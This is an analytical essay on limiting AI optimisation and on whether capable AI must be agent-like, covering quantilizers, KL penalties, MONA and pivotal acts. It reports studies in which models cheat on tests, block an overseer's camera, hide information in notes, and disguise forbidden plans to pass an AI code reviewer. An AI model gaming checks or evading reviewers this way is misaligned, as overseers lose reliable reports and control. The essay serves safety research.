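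The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed agents with aspirations, which aim to meet a target instead of exceeding it. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), an agent measures its results on several scales and keeps its expected totals within a target set. There are usually many policies that do this, so the agent can use safety criteria to choose among them.

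Suppose an agent's target is an average of 100 doses of a medicine, and its available plans produce 0, 60 or 200. It can meet the target by choosing the 60-dose plan with probability 5/7 and the 200-dose plan with probability 2/7, or by choosing the 0-dose and 200-dose plans with equal probability. If the 200-dose plan involves seizing other laboratories, the agent does that 29 per cent of the time with the first mixture and 50 per cent of the time with the second. The safety criteria therefore have to cover what is wrong with the 200-dose plan.

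Unlike a quantilizer, an aspiration-based agent doesn't need a trusted base distribution. But it also lacks the unstated human caution that a quantilizer partly inherits from that distribution, so it is only as cautious as its safety criteria make it. If the task requires nearly the most anyone could achieve, few policies will meet the target, and the agent will have few to choose from when it applies those criteria.

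Another idea, which Forethought compares to quantilizers, is to make AIs risk-averse by giving them diminishing returns on resources. For example, an AI might value resources by their square root. A guaranteed 100 units is then worth 10 to it, but a 60 per cent chance of 250 units is worth only about 9.5, although the gamble yields 150 units on average. Such an AI still maximises its expected utility, but it gets fewer resources on average than it could. It would turn down many gambles on seizing power, but it might still try if it were nearly certain to succeed.

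### Penalties for leaving a base model

Developers of language models already use a limit that resembles quantilizing. They first train a base model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, so that training maximises

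average reward − λ × (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust λ during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value.

Too much optimisation can make answers worse by the measure people care about. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this by letting one "gold-standard" reward model stand in for people and training other reward models on its judgements. They then optimised a language model against these imperfect copies. The gold-standard score rose at first and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the divergence from the base model, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model and its data, the gold-standard score followed

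*d*(*a* − *b d*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

For illustration, let *a* be 0.8 and *b* be 0.2. The best-of-*n* score then peaks at *d* = 2 (4 nats), which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. The entire benefit is gone at *d* = 4 (16 nats), which corresponds to choosing the best of about 24 million, so the decline can be slow as *n* grows.

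Later work found the same pattern with different methods. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The reinforcement-learning formula and a simple quadratic in *d* both fitted well, and about equally so. Correcting for the length of answers, which models can exploit, didn't solve the problem. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

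These results give developers a selfish reason to stop short of optimal, because optimising past the peak makes the product worse. But the peak is only where *average* quality stops rising. A rare catastrophe might become much more likely well before the peak without noticeably changing the average.

The penalty is also weaker than a quantilizer's limit, because it restricts the average logarithm of the factor by which probabilities change, while a quantilizer restricts the largest factor. Suppose the base model would take some action once in a trillion times, and training makes the model take it once in a hundred. If nothing else changes, the divergence from the base model is only about 0.22 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence could take the action at most 1.25 times in a trillion.

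*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that a model can get an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the base model and being no more useful. This can happen when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. If one action in a trillion is mistakenly given a reward of a billion, taking it once in a hundred times adds 10 million to the average reward, with only a tiny penalty for differing from the base model. When the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty can make the model more useful. The errors in the reward models tested in the study seemed to be light-tailed, but those in other sources of reward might not be.

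*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies another weakness. A base model only predicts what a trusted person would do, and it may be unsure in unfamiliar situations. Suppose the person would never disable a certain kind of alarm, but the model gives this theory a 99 per cent probability and gives 1 per cent to the theory that the person always would. An agent that disables one such alarm receives a penalty of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, whereas a penalty based on the person's actual behaviour would be infinite. The model then gives the second theory a probability of 100 per cent and predicts that the agent will disable every alarm of this kind, so doing it again adds no penalty.

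Cohen and colleagues prove that the penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent in cases like this. Their proof uses the mathematics of how simply a program can describe a pattern. They accept that today's systems are too weak to show the exact failure, but when they trained a language model with reinforcement learning, they found evidence that the theory is plausibly relevant in practice. A quantilizer would have a similar problem if its base distribution came from the same uncertain predictions.

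Their alternative is the rule "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In the alarm example, the agent could not disable the alarm, because the person might well leave it on. This rule is much safer, but the hardest tasks involve many unfamiliar situations, where a cautious model can't confidently predict whether the person would take most actions, so the rule would forbid them.

Recent work also suggests that no single penalty strength both allows large improvements and reliably keeps a model close to where it started. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simple form of reinforcement learning. To bring a model's regret (its shortfall from optimal performance) down to a small amount ε, developers must shrink the penalty's strength roughly in proportion to ε. A penalty this weak may have little effect until the best answers have become exponentially rarer.

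*ARMOR* (2026) reports a similar conflict in an experiment. The researchers trained a mathematics model until just before its results began to deteriorate, then continued training with a penalty for moving away from that best version. The usual kind of penalty didn't keep training stable while letting the model improve. A much stronger one, with a weight of 1 compared with 0.001 for the language model DeepSeek-R1, made training more stable but stopped the model from improving. The study measured training instability, not harm to people, but it shows that restricting every change equally also blocks useful ones.

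### Rewarding only short-term results

Another approach is to let an AI optimise strongly over a short period but never train it to plan beyond that. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval"), tested this against multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI uses one step to set up an undeserved reward at a later step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an AI more likely to repeat early steps that led to a high reward later, even if nobody understands why they helped. MONA trains each step only on its immediate results and on an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be. The AI can still follow a long plan, but only if the overseer sees the value of each step in advance.

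There were three test environments:

- **Writing software:** a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass them. With ordinary training it learned to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, an overseer judged the tests themselves, so the model gained nothing in the first step by making the second one easier.
- **Reviewing loans:** a model wrote notes about an applicant and then made a decision from the notes. Ordinary training encouraged it to hide a sensitive fact about the applicant in the notes, because a biased reward made that fact useful later. MONA removed this incentive.
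- **Moving boxes:** an agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole, watched by a camera that would end the task. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes for extra reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as its designers wanted.

MONA agents got less of the flawed reward in these tests but did better at the intended task. MONA reduces performance when a good strategy looks bad to the overseer. A chess program might find a queen sacrifice that wins twenty moves later, but an overseer who can't see the win will disapprove, and MONA will train the program not to play it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* favours short-horizon training over a general limit on optimisation, because short-horizon training needn't reduce performance over short periods.

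MONA also doesn't stop an AI from exploiting the reward within a single step. If a false claim wins the overseer's approval immediately, training will encourage it. The experiments also used small environments in which the researchers already knew what the cheating would look like.

For very hard tasks, the performance lost by using MONA depends on how much easier it is to recognise a useful step than to think of one. If some essential steps towards a nanomachine make no sense to people until the machine works, MONA will discourage those steps along with the harmful ones.

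### Raising a limit only as far as the task needs

Yudkowsky suggested a more direct limit in the first dialogue with Ngo. Developers could restrict the AI's attention window (the amount of recent information it can use at once) or some other internal setting. They would raise the limit slowly and stop as soon as the AI could do the task. He listed this among several obvious tactics for reducing the danger, but didn't think all of them together would make a pivotal act safe.

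Limiting search depth is one way this might work. If an AI has ten options at each step, searching six steps ahead covers a million sequences of actions, and nine steps covers a billion. Suppose the shortest solution takes eight steps and the shortest breakout takes twelve. An AI that looks eight steps ahead can then solve the task without finding a complete breakout plan. But if a breakout takes five steps and would make the task much easier, the AI will find it before it finds an honest solution.

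Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI can get around a limited attention window if something it can still see carries information about earlier events. For example, it might leave notes in a file and read them later. Developers could delete such files, but they would have to find every place where information could survive. A long project also needs some record of what has happened.

Some systems also make it easier than others to adjust how much they optimise. Yudkowsky said that people could make MuZero, another of DeepMind's game-playing programs, search more deeply just by changing a setting, but couldn't do the same with GPT-3. He expected dangerous AI to have a setting like MuZero's. Developers can now make many language models reason for longer before they answer. They can increase this reasoning time gradually, but anyone else who obtains the model can increase it too.

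Raising a limit slowly is safest if small failures appear before large ones, but *Embedded Agency* gives a reason to doubt that they will. A system that optimises weakly may mainly exploit chance errors in its score. It may take a much stronger search to produce something that deliberately works against its designers and that might have reason to hide until testing was over. Developers could then see steady improvement and no warning signs until they had raised the limit too far.

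Yudkowsky asked what people would do with an intelligence weakened in this way, even if the limit held. He said that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe one. Whether any setting leaves the AI both useful and safe depends on the task people choose.

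## How demanding a pivotal act is

Yudkowsky thinks the task has to be a pivotal act, one large enough to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. The harder the easiest pivotal act is, the closer to optimal an AI must be to perform it. Whether weak or deliberately limited systems are of any use therefore depends on Premise 1 of the accident argument, that someone must carry out some very hard task.

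### Why a safe AI is not enough

In Yudkowsky's view, a developer who builds an AI too weak to be dangerous and uses it for ordinary work does nothing to stop others from building a dangerous one. AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects about five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first group gaining that ability. If all the leading developers agreed to stop at a safe level, they would only delay this, because better methods would let smaller groups build a dangerous AI with less computing power.

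Yudkowsky also argues that a weak AI couldn't stop the other groups. These groups are about as capable as anyone who might want to stop them, so stopping them takes abilities people don't have. He told Ngo he couldn't think of anything decisive to do with an AI barely smarter than a human, apart from having it build an aligned superintelligence. If a slightly better mind were enough, he would be gathering the smartest people alive to perform the pivotal act themselves.

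An AI no smarter than a human could still do things that people can't, because developers can run many copies of it. If a research problem needs 10,000 years of skilled work and divides up well, 100 people would take a century and 10,000 copies would take a year. Yudkowsky's comparison with a group of clever people accounts for the quality of the thinking but not the quantity.

### Melting chips as a measure

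In the Ngo and Yudkowsky transcript, Yudkowsky uses melting the world's AI chips, or GPUs, as his example of a pivotal act because it needs roughly the right amount of power and is about as politically unacceptable as any act he thinks would work. He doesn't think it is the easiest act to do safely, since it would require nanomachines to operate in the open world with all its complications. He has an easier one in mind that is just as unacceptable, and talking about melting chips lets him avoid defending it.

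Yudkowsky later called the example a mild overestimate of the power required. An overestimate shows how much power would be enough, but premise 1 depends on the minimum. His evidence about the minimum is that people have looked for an easier act and not found one. This is good evidence that no easy act is obvious, but much weaker evidence that none exists. Critics also can't check how much easier his own candidate is, because he hasn't said what it is.

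### Proofs, patterns and predicted text

Yudkowsky thought a non-agentic theorem prover was possible. He said that if one could save the world, building it would immediately become the most important line of research, though he still wouldn't know how to build it without killing everybody. He said much the same about an act that needed only superb pattern recognition. But he knows of no theorem or pattern that would stop other people from building dangerous AI, so progress in AI mathematics doesn't address his concern unless somebody can name one.

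Ngo started with mathematics because he saw it as the clearest case of hard thinking without agency. He didn't claim that a theorem would save the world, but he hoped to extend the point to science, including alignment, which he treated as a particularly hard scientific problem. Yudkowsky couldn't see why they would learn much about science from mathematics.

Some people have proposed a pivotal act that consists only of predicting text, such as having a model predict a paper from 2060 that solves alignment. Yudkowsky replied that this is an attempt to get fully general abilities by predicting text about deep, agent-like reasoning, and that it doesn't help. To predict the paper's solution correctly, the model would have to work out the solution itself. A model that only imitated the style of such a paper would be much safer, but the paper it wrote would be useless.

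### Nanotechnology

An AI that designs nanomachines has to predict how unfamiliar molecules will behave and plan a route from proteins to tiny factories to finished machines. It doesn't obviously need to understand people. Yudkowsky considered nanomachine design lethally dangerous, but less so than alignment research.

Ngo asked how designing nanomachines differed from predicting how proteins fold, which AlphaFold 2 could already do. Yudkowsky agreed that a lot might depend on the answer. He said that if the two tasks took the same kind of thinking, people could perhaps design nanomachines with an AlphaFold 3 as safe as AlphaFold 2. He imagined an AI that builds nanomachines as a beaver builds dams, using specialised abilities and never learning enough about the wider world to notice people. He counted this among the more plausible miracles that anyone could describe in advance, but he didn't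 expect it. He thought anyone who could explain why no AI was already designing nanomachines would see that the work involves different kinds of thinking.

However, one system needn't do all of that thinking. Ngo pointed out that a spinning wheel is trivial for an engineer but very hard for evolution, so people who do the parts a narrow AI can't may get much more from it than any narrow animal could achieve alone. For example, chemists could choose the subproblems and run the experiments while the AI predicted how each part would behave.

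A reader of the transcript asked why melting GPUs would take so much more alignment work than self-driving cars. The reader argued that the machines doing the melting could learn to recognise chips accurately and follow fixed rules for moving and copying themselves. Another reader answered that the difficulty lay in aligning the AI that designed the machines. The first reader then suggested telling that AI little beyond physics and chemistry, and testing its designs in simulations and isolated environments.

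This would deprive the AI of much of the knowledge it needs to deceive people, but the machines would still have to operate among people. Someone would have to decide, for instance, what the machines should do about a chip inside a hospital scanner. People could write such rules themselves, but they would have to get them right before releasing the machines, because they might not be able to recall them.

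### Monitoring and persuasion

Ngo suggested two acts that depend more on politics. In the first, AI would help monitor every project that might produce AGI, closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either worrying that the other was secretly racing ahead. The AI would need to be good at inspection and data analysis, which seem to take little agency.

Yudkowsky replied that countries have never behaved this way, and that any monitoring they would accept would fail once knowledge of how to build AGI spread. He also asked why governments couldn't do it now, since the AI contributed so little. One possible answer is that AI could make inspection less intrusive. A government may refuse to let a rival's inspectors read its code, but accept software that reports only whether a data centre is training a forbidden kind of model. That would make an agreement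 easier to reach, but only if governments wanted one.

In Ngo's second proposal, AI would provide arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger compelling enough to scare world leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky called this superhuman manipulation, "just about the worst domain to try to align". His reply is convincing if the AI searches for whatever words will move a president, but less so for a demonstration that sceptics can repeat in their own laboratories, such as a test in which an AI deceives its operators. People would be responding to the test's result, so the AI would need no special skill at persuasion.

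### Getting AI to do alignment research

Ngo's first suggestion was to have AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. He thought this research mainly involved solving intellectual problems, which takes less agency than gaining power, so he expected AI to excel at it first.

Yudkowsky thought alignment research was an even more dangerous task to give an AI than designing nanotechnology. An AI that designs nanomachines might not need to know much about minds, but he thought one that solves alignment would have to write code for AI and model human psychology in great detail. Those skills could help it improve itself and manipulate its operators.

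He also rejected the distinction between solving intellectual problems and achieving things in the world, because every output has effects. He said that solving a problem is dangerous when it brings harmful strategies within easy reach. He expected that 98 per cent of the first workable alignment method would be keeping an AI from thinking about dangerous topics it didn't need, and 2 per cent would be letting it think about a dangerous topic without finding a lethal strategy. An AI that does alignment research can't avoid those topics if it is studying them.

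Yudkowsky saw a chicken-and-egg problem, since people would need an aligned AI before they could trust it to build another. The problem is less severe if people can check the research in small pieces. One system could help build a tool for inspecting a slightly stronger system, which could then help build the next tool. But mistakes can accumulate. If each generation has a 2 per cent chance of passing on a serious flaw that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such flaw over 20 generations is about 33 per cent.

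A reader defended the plan by arguing that alignment research requires less ability than a pivotal act. People can already do productive alignment research but can't perform a pivotal act, so there must be some range of ability in which an AI does alignment research better than people but still can't perform a pivotal act. The reader admitted that AI might pass through this range very quickly. The reader also thought that many safety measures, such as quantilizing, make an AI less capable, so an AI strong enough to cause a catastrophe might be too weak to prevent one after it is made safe.

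This is a good argument that the range exists, but it doesn't show that AI within the range could finish the work. People have done useful alignment research for years without solving the problem, and an AI slightly better than them might need many more years.

Yudkowsky expected AI to spend less than five years around human level before someone could make it dangerous by increasing its power. The essay *The Problem* gives a reason to expect this period to be short. The width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains, but developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

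How long developers take to cross the range depends on its width. If it covers a hundredfold increase in effective computing power, developers who manage a tenfold increase each year will cross it in two years, and those who manage a threefold increase each year will take just over four. *The Problem* also predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. Such a mix could help Ngo's plan if the AI were superhuman at alignment research and poor at deceiving people, but the opposite mix is also possible.

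### A test with measurable failures

Some alignment research needs neither a pivotal act nor much human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on ten known faults in language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

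For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could see one another's results.

People chose the benchmarks (standard tests) and set the rules. The agents couldn't train on benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and another AI checked their code before each run. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. Within these limits, the agents decided what to try.

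A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result when the scores are uneven. A method that closes 81 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 1 per cent on another scores 9 per cent overall, although the ordinary average is 41 per cent.

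For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always reduced the fault in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of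 one researcher's time, though the $960 leaves out the cost of the chips.

These agents were far from optimal. In two runs on agreement with false beliefs, complete teams closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap to perfect performance. A system can therefore do useful alignment research while performing well below the optimum.

The test also produced some small accidents. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but some had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. Among the cheating attempts, only the lucky reruns ranked near the top. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

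In an early trial of AI aligning its successor, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best solution brought the model's alignment score to 65 per cent. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The trial resembles Ngo's plan, but the unfinished model had already had some alignment training, and the scores covered only the same ten faults.

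In all these experiments, people already knew what was wrong and how to measure it. A fault that first appears in a more capable model has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues contrast their tasks with harder ones, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't report. They cite a warning by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks because people may miss the researchers' errors. Yudkowsky's objection is mainly about this harder work. He feared having AI write AI code, and the agents did so without causing a disaster, but they were far too weak to test his prediction about systems that could solve the rest of the problem.

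### A test without a score

In open-ended research, an agent has no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the structure and control of language models' personas and the other on detecting when new data doesn't fit a model. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

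Each agent ran Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for chips, and internet access. People intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents gave up too quickly on promising ideas, which they tested on small or artificial datasets. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections the authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

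When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Newer models may do better.

The agents' weaknesses matter for Ngo's claim that alignment research takes little agency. The agents abandoned ambitious aims after setbacks, left available time and money unused, and didn't start again when an approach wasn't working. Training AI to overcome these weaknesses would mean training it to pursue goals more persistently, which Soares would expect good long-term research to require. Developers could instead leave those decisions to people. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. This needs less agency from the AI, but it limits progress to the speed at which people can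 make good decisions.

### Many modest steps

Paul Christiano rejected the idea of a pivotal act in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's later essay. He argued that aligned AIs can reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly and using up opportunities an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. For example, if well-behaved AIs have already repaired most software flaws, a rogue AI will find fewer computers to break into. None of these steps has to be decisive. Christiano thought that looking for a single decisive act leads to unrealistic ideas about the future and about what AI companies should do.

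*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* also criticises Yudkowsky's apparent support for using AI to intervene so forcefully, and proposes that many people and institutions could bring about the necessary change together. Another critic thought the pivotal-act framing assumes that future technology will greatly favour attack over defence. They accepted that biotechnology probably favours attack today, but believed people could reduce the danger without a pivotal act.

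Rob Bensinger, who published the dialogues for MIRI, defended the framing. He didn't believe that a smooth process would make the world safe without any major deliberate action, and he thought people would need new technology to stop AGI from spreading. Someone else proposed automating research and development, comparing this to the Green Revolution, which raised crop yields by improving a process. A sceptic called this too vague and asked for a plan described from start to finish. That request is fair, but Yudkowsky's side hasn't met it either, since its public example is an act that Yudkowsky says nobody should carry out.

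Some people who agree that humanity needs a pivotal act still wouldn't recommend that AI companies attempt one. One of them argued that such acts take very good judgement, which people racing to make AI more capable haven't shown. A company that planned to destroy its rivals' chips would also have to keep the plan secret, which would rule out most outside checks on its AI.

### What happens to accident risk

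If no single task is decisive, developers can use the weakest system that will do each job, and they can learn from failures. But the programme as a whole may still be unsafe. If 100 projects each have an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent. If each has a 1 per cent chance, it is about 63 per cent.

Competitors are a separate source of risk. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance per year of building an AI that causes a catastrophe. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 87 per cent. If better methods and rules halve each developer's risk every year, that chance never exceeds about 18 per cent. Gradual improvements can therefore prevent most of the danger without any single year's improvement being decisive.

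Yudkowsky worries that the number of developers won't stay at ten. If it doubles every year while each developer's risk halves, the yearly chance of catastrophe stays at about 10 per cent. Modest steps must therefore reduce the risk faster than dangerous AI spreads, and must also work on developers who don't want to cooperate. Better alignment methods help little if a developer ignores them because they slow its products down.

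Competition also affects how far short of optimal a careful developer's AI can fall. If a reckless developer's AI finds software flaws faster than other people's AIs can repair them, the defenders need stronger systems or many more copies. Defenders may have more computing power and better access to the software they protect, so they may manage with individually weaker AI. Those advantages may not be enough if some attacks are much easier to invent than to stop, as Yudkowsky expects of nanotechnology. Careful developers would then have to build stronger AI or stop reckless ones from building theirs, which would bring back the need for something like a pivotal act.

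## Whether skill at hard tasks has come with agent-like accidents

By late 2026, AI could solve research-level mathematics problems and work on one task for days, and some AI agents had caused accidents. This is relevant to premise 3 of the accident argument, that the first systems able to do very hard tasks will be agent-like. But developers trained most of these systems both to act and to solve problems, so the two abilities appearing together doesn't show that one requires the other.

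### What each side expected in 2021

In the first dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo found it plausible that people would build AI that understood the world much better than humans do but was much less agentic. His example was a theorem prover trained on problems set by another AI. He thought the prover could become far better than any human at proving theorems without having goals about the real world. He also thought that an AI trained only on short tasks might lose track of long ones.

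Ngo's main evidence was GPT-3, which could do some reasoning without being very agentic. He added that he would have been much less optimistic if language models had learned to reason only after reinforcement learning on tasks in complex environments.

Yudkowsky suspected that making networks larger with no other change ("Stack More Layers") would not be enough to make GPT-6 a true AGI. He thought GPT-3 combined huge numbers of shallow memorised patterns, and that its training had not produced the deeper problem-solving patterns that general intelligence needs.

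OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't test Yudkowsky's prediction, because OpenAI did much more than add layers. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, including on long tasks where the model uses tools. Language models could reason to some extent before this training, as Ngo said, but the strongest ones have had a great deal of the training he thought would make them more agentic, which counts partly against his view.

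### Hard mathematics

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch's corrections affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, but errors in the original problems can't account for most of the rise.

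These problems have definite answers that a program can check. A model can sometimes reach the right answer without being able to prove it, so a high score is strong evidence of mathematical skill but weaker evidence that every argument was sound.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), one result concerns where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros. This result is related to the Riemann hypothesis, which was on Ngo's list of tasks, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians still have to judge whether the theorems are new or important, because a Lean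 proof doesn't show that.

These results are consistent with both Yudkowsky's and Ngo's views. Yudkowsky had already conceded that a program might prove theorems slightly beyond human reach by combining shallow patterns with a deep search. Ngo was making a stronger claim, about an AI that understood mathematics more deeply than people do and perhaps understood nothing else. GPT-6 Astra isn't that kind of AI, because it can also spend days breaking into a simulated computer network. This combination of skills fits Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars, but it doesn't test the comparison, because GPT-6 Astra was trained on both kinds of task.

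The model that wrote the manuscripts might be closer to Ngo's example, but outsiders would need to test how it behaves on tasks other than mathematics to find out. A long proof is poor evidence either way, because a system that pursued one goal for days and a system that made many short attempts can produce proofs that look the same.

### How long a model can keep going

METR's time horizons are the main record of how well models handle long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives each model over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and estimates the length of task the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. METR later put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours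 or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with the rise from minutes to hours.

By June 2026, cheating had made the measurement even less certain. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats cheating attempts.

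| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. A model with a long time horizon can still be unreliable. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent time horizon of 11.3 hours and is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work. It would complete 80 per cent of tasks that take a person about 3.6 hours, but would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take about ten minutes.

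Newer evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route through them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models received no guidance beyond their objective, which was to gain administrative control of part of the network.

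Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. These are hours of running time, so they aren't directly comparable with METR's figures, which are hours of human work.

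During the test, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks. The behaviour supports Soares's argument that a task full of surprises requires something that can reason about results as they arrive. It also weakens any hope that AI would soon lose track of a long task, although none of these runs came close to testing months of work.

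AISI tested the models without their usual safeguards, on a small network that no human defenders were watching. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access than AISI intended. Breaking into the network was the assigned task, so the successful runs weren't accidents. They show some of the skill an AI would need for an accidental breakout, but not that an AI would attempt one.

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI had expected to use the test for several months. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public about two weeks before the results came out, with stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested. If other skills improve this quickly, there may be little time to use an AI that is good at science but too weak to escape.

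### Cheating when a task is impossible

An impossible task shows what a model does when it can't get a good score honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in two sets of programming problems to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating.

In a study of eight models, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of tasks from large software projects when one expected answer was wrong, but on only 2.9 per cent of tasks that involved writing a single function. Harder tasks might encourage more cheating, but the models also had more tools on the larger projects, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

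More capable models generally cheated more in the larger projects, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Letting models submit several times, with feedback on which tests had failed, raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 per cent in one version of the test. It also raised the success rate on ordinary tasks from 80 to 83 per cent. Feedback that helps a model correct its mistakes can therefore also help it cheat.

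Instructions made a large difference to how often models cheated. On one set of small tasks, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help on large projects, the rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for OpenAI's o3, but changed much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

An AI with a fixed goal of passing tests at any cost would have no reason to stop when given the option. These results therefore fit Christiano's picture of a system whose user can change what it pursues by changing the prompt. But the change was incomplete, and people can't offer the option to stop on every impossible task if they don't know which tasks are impossible.

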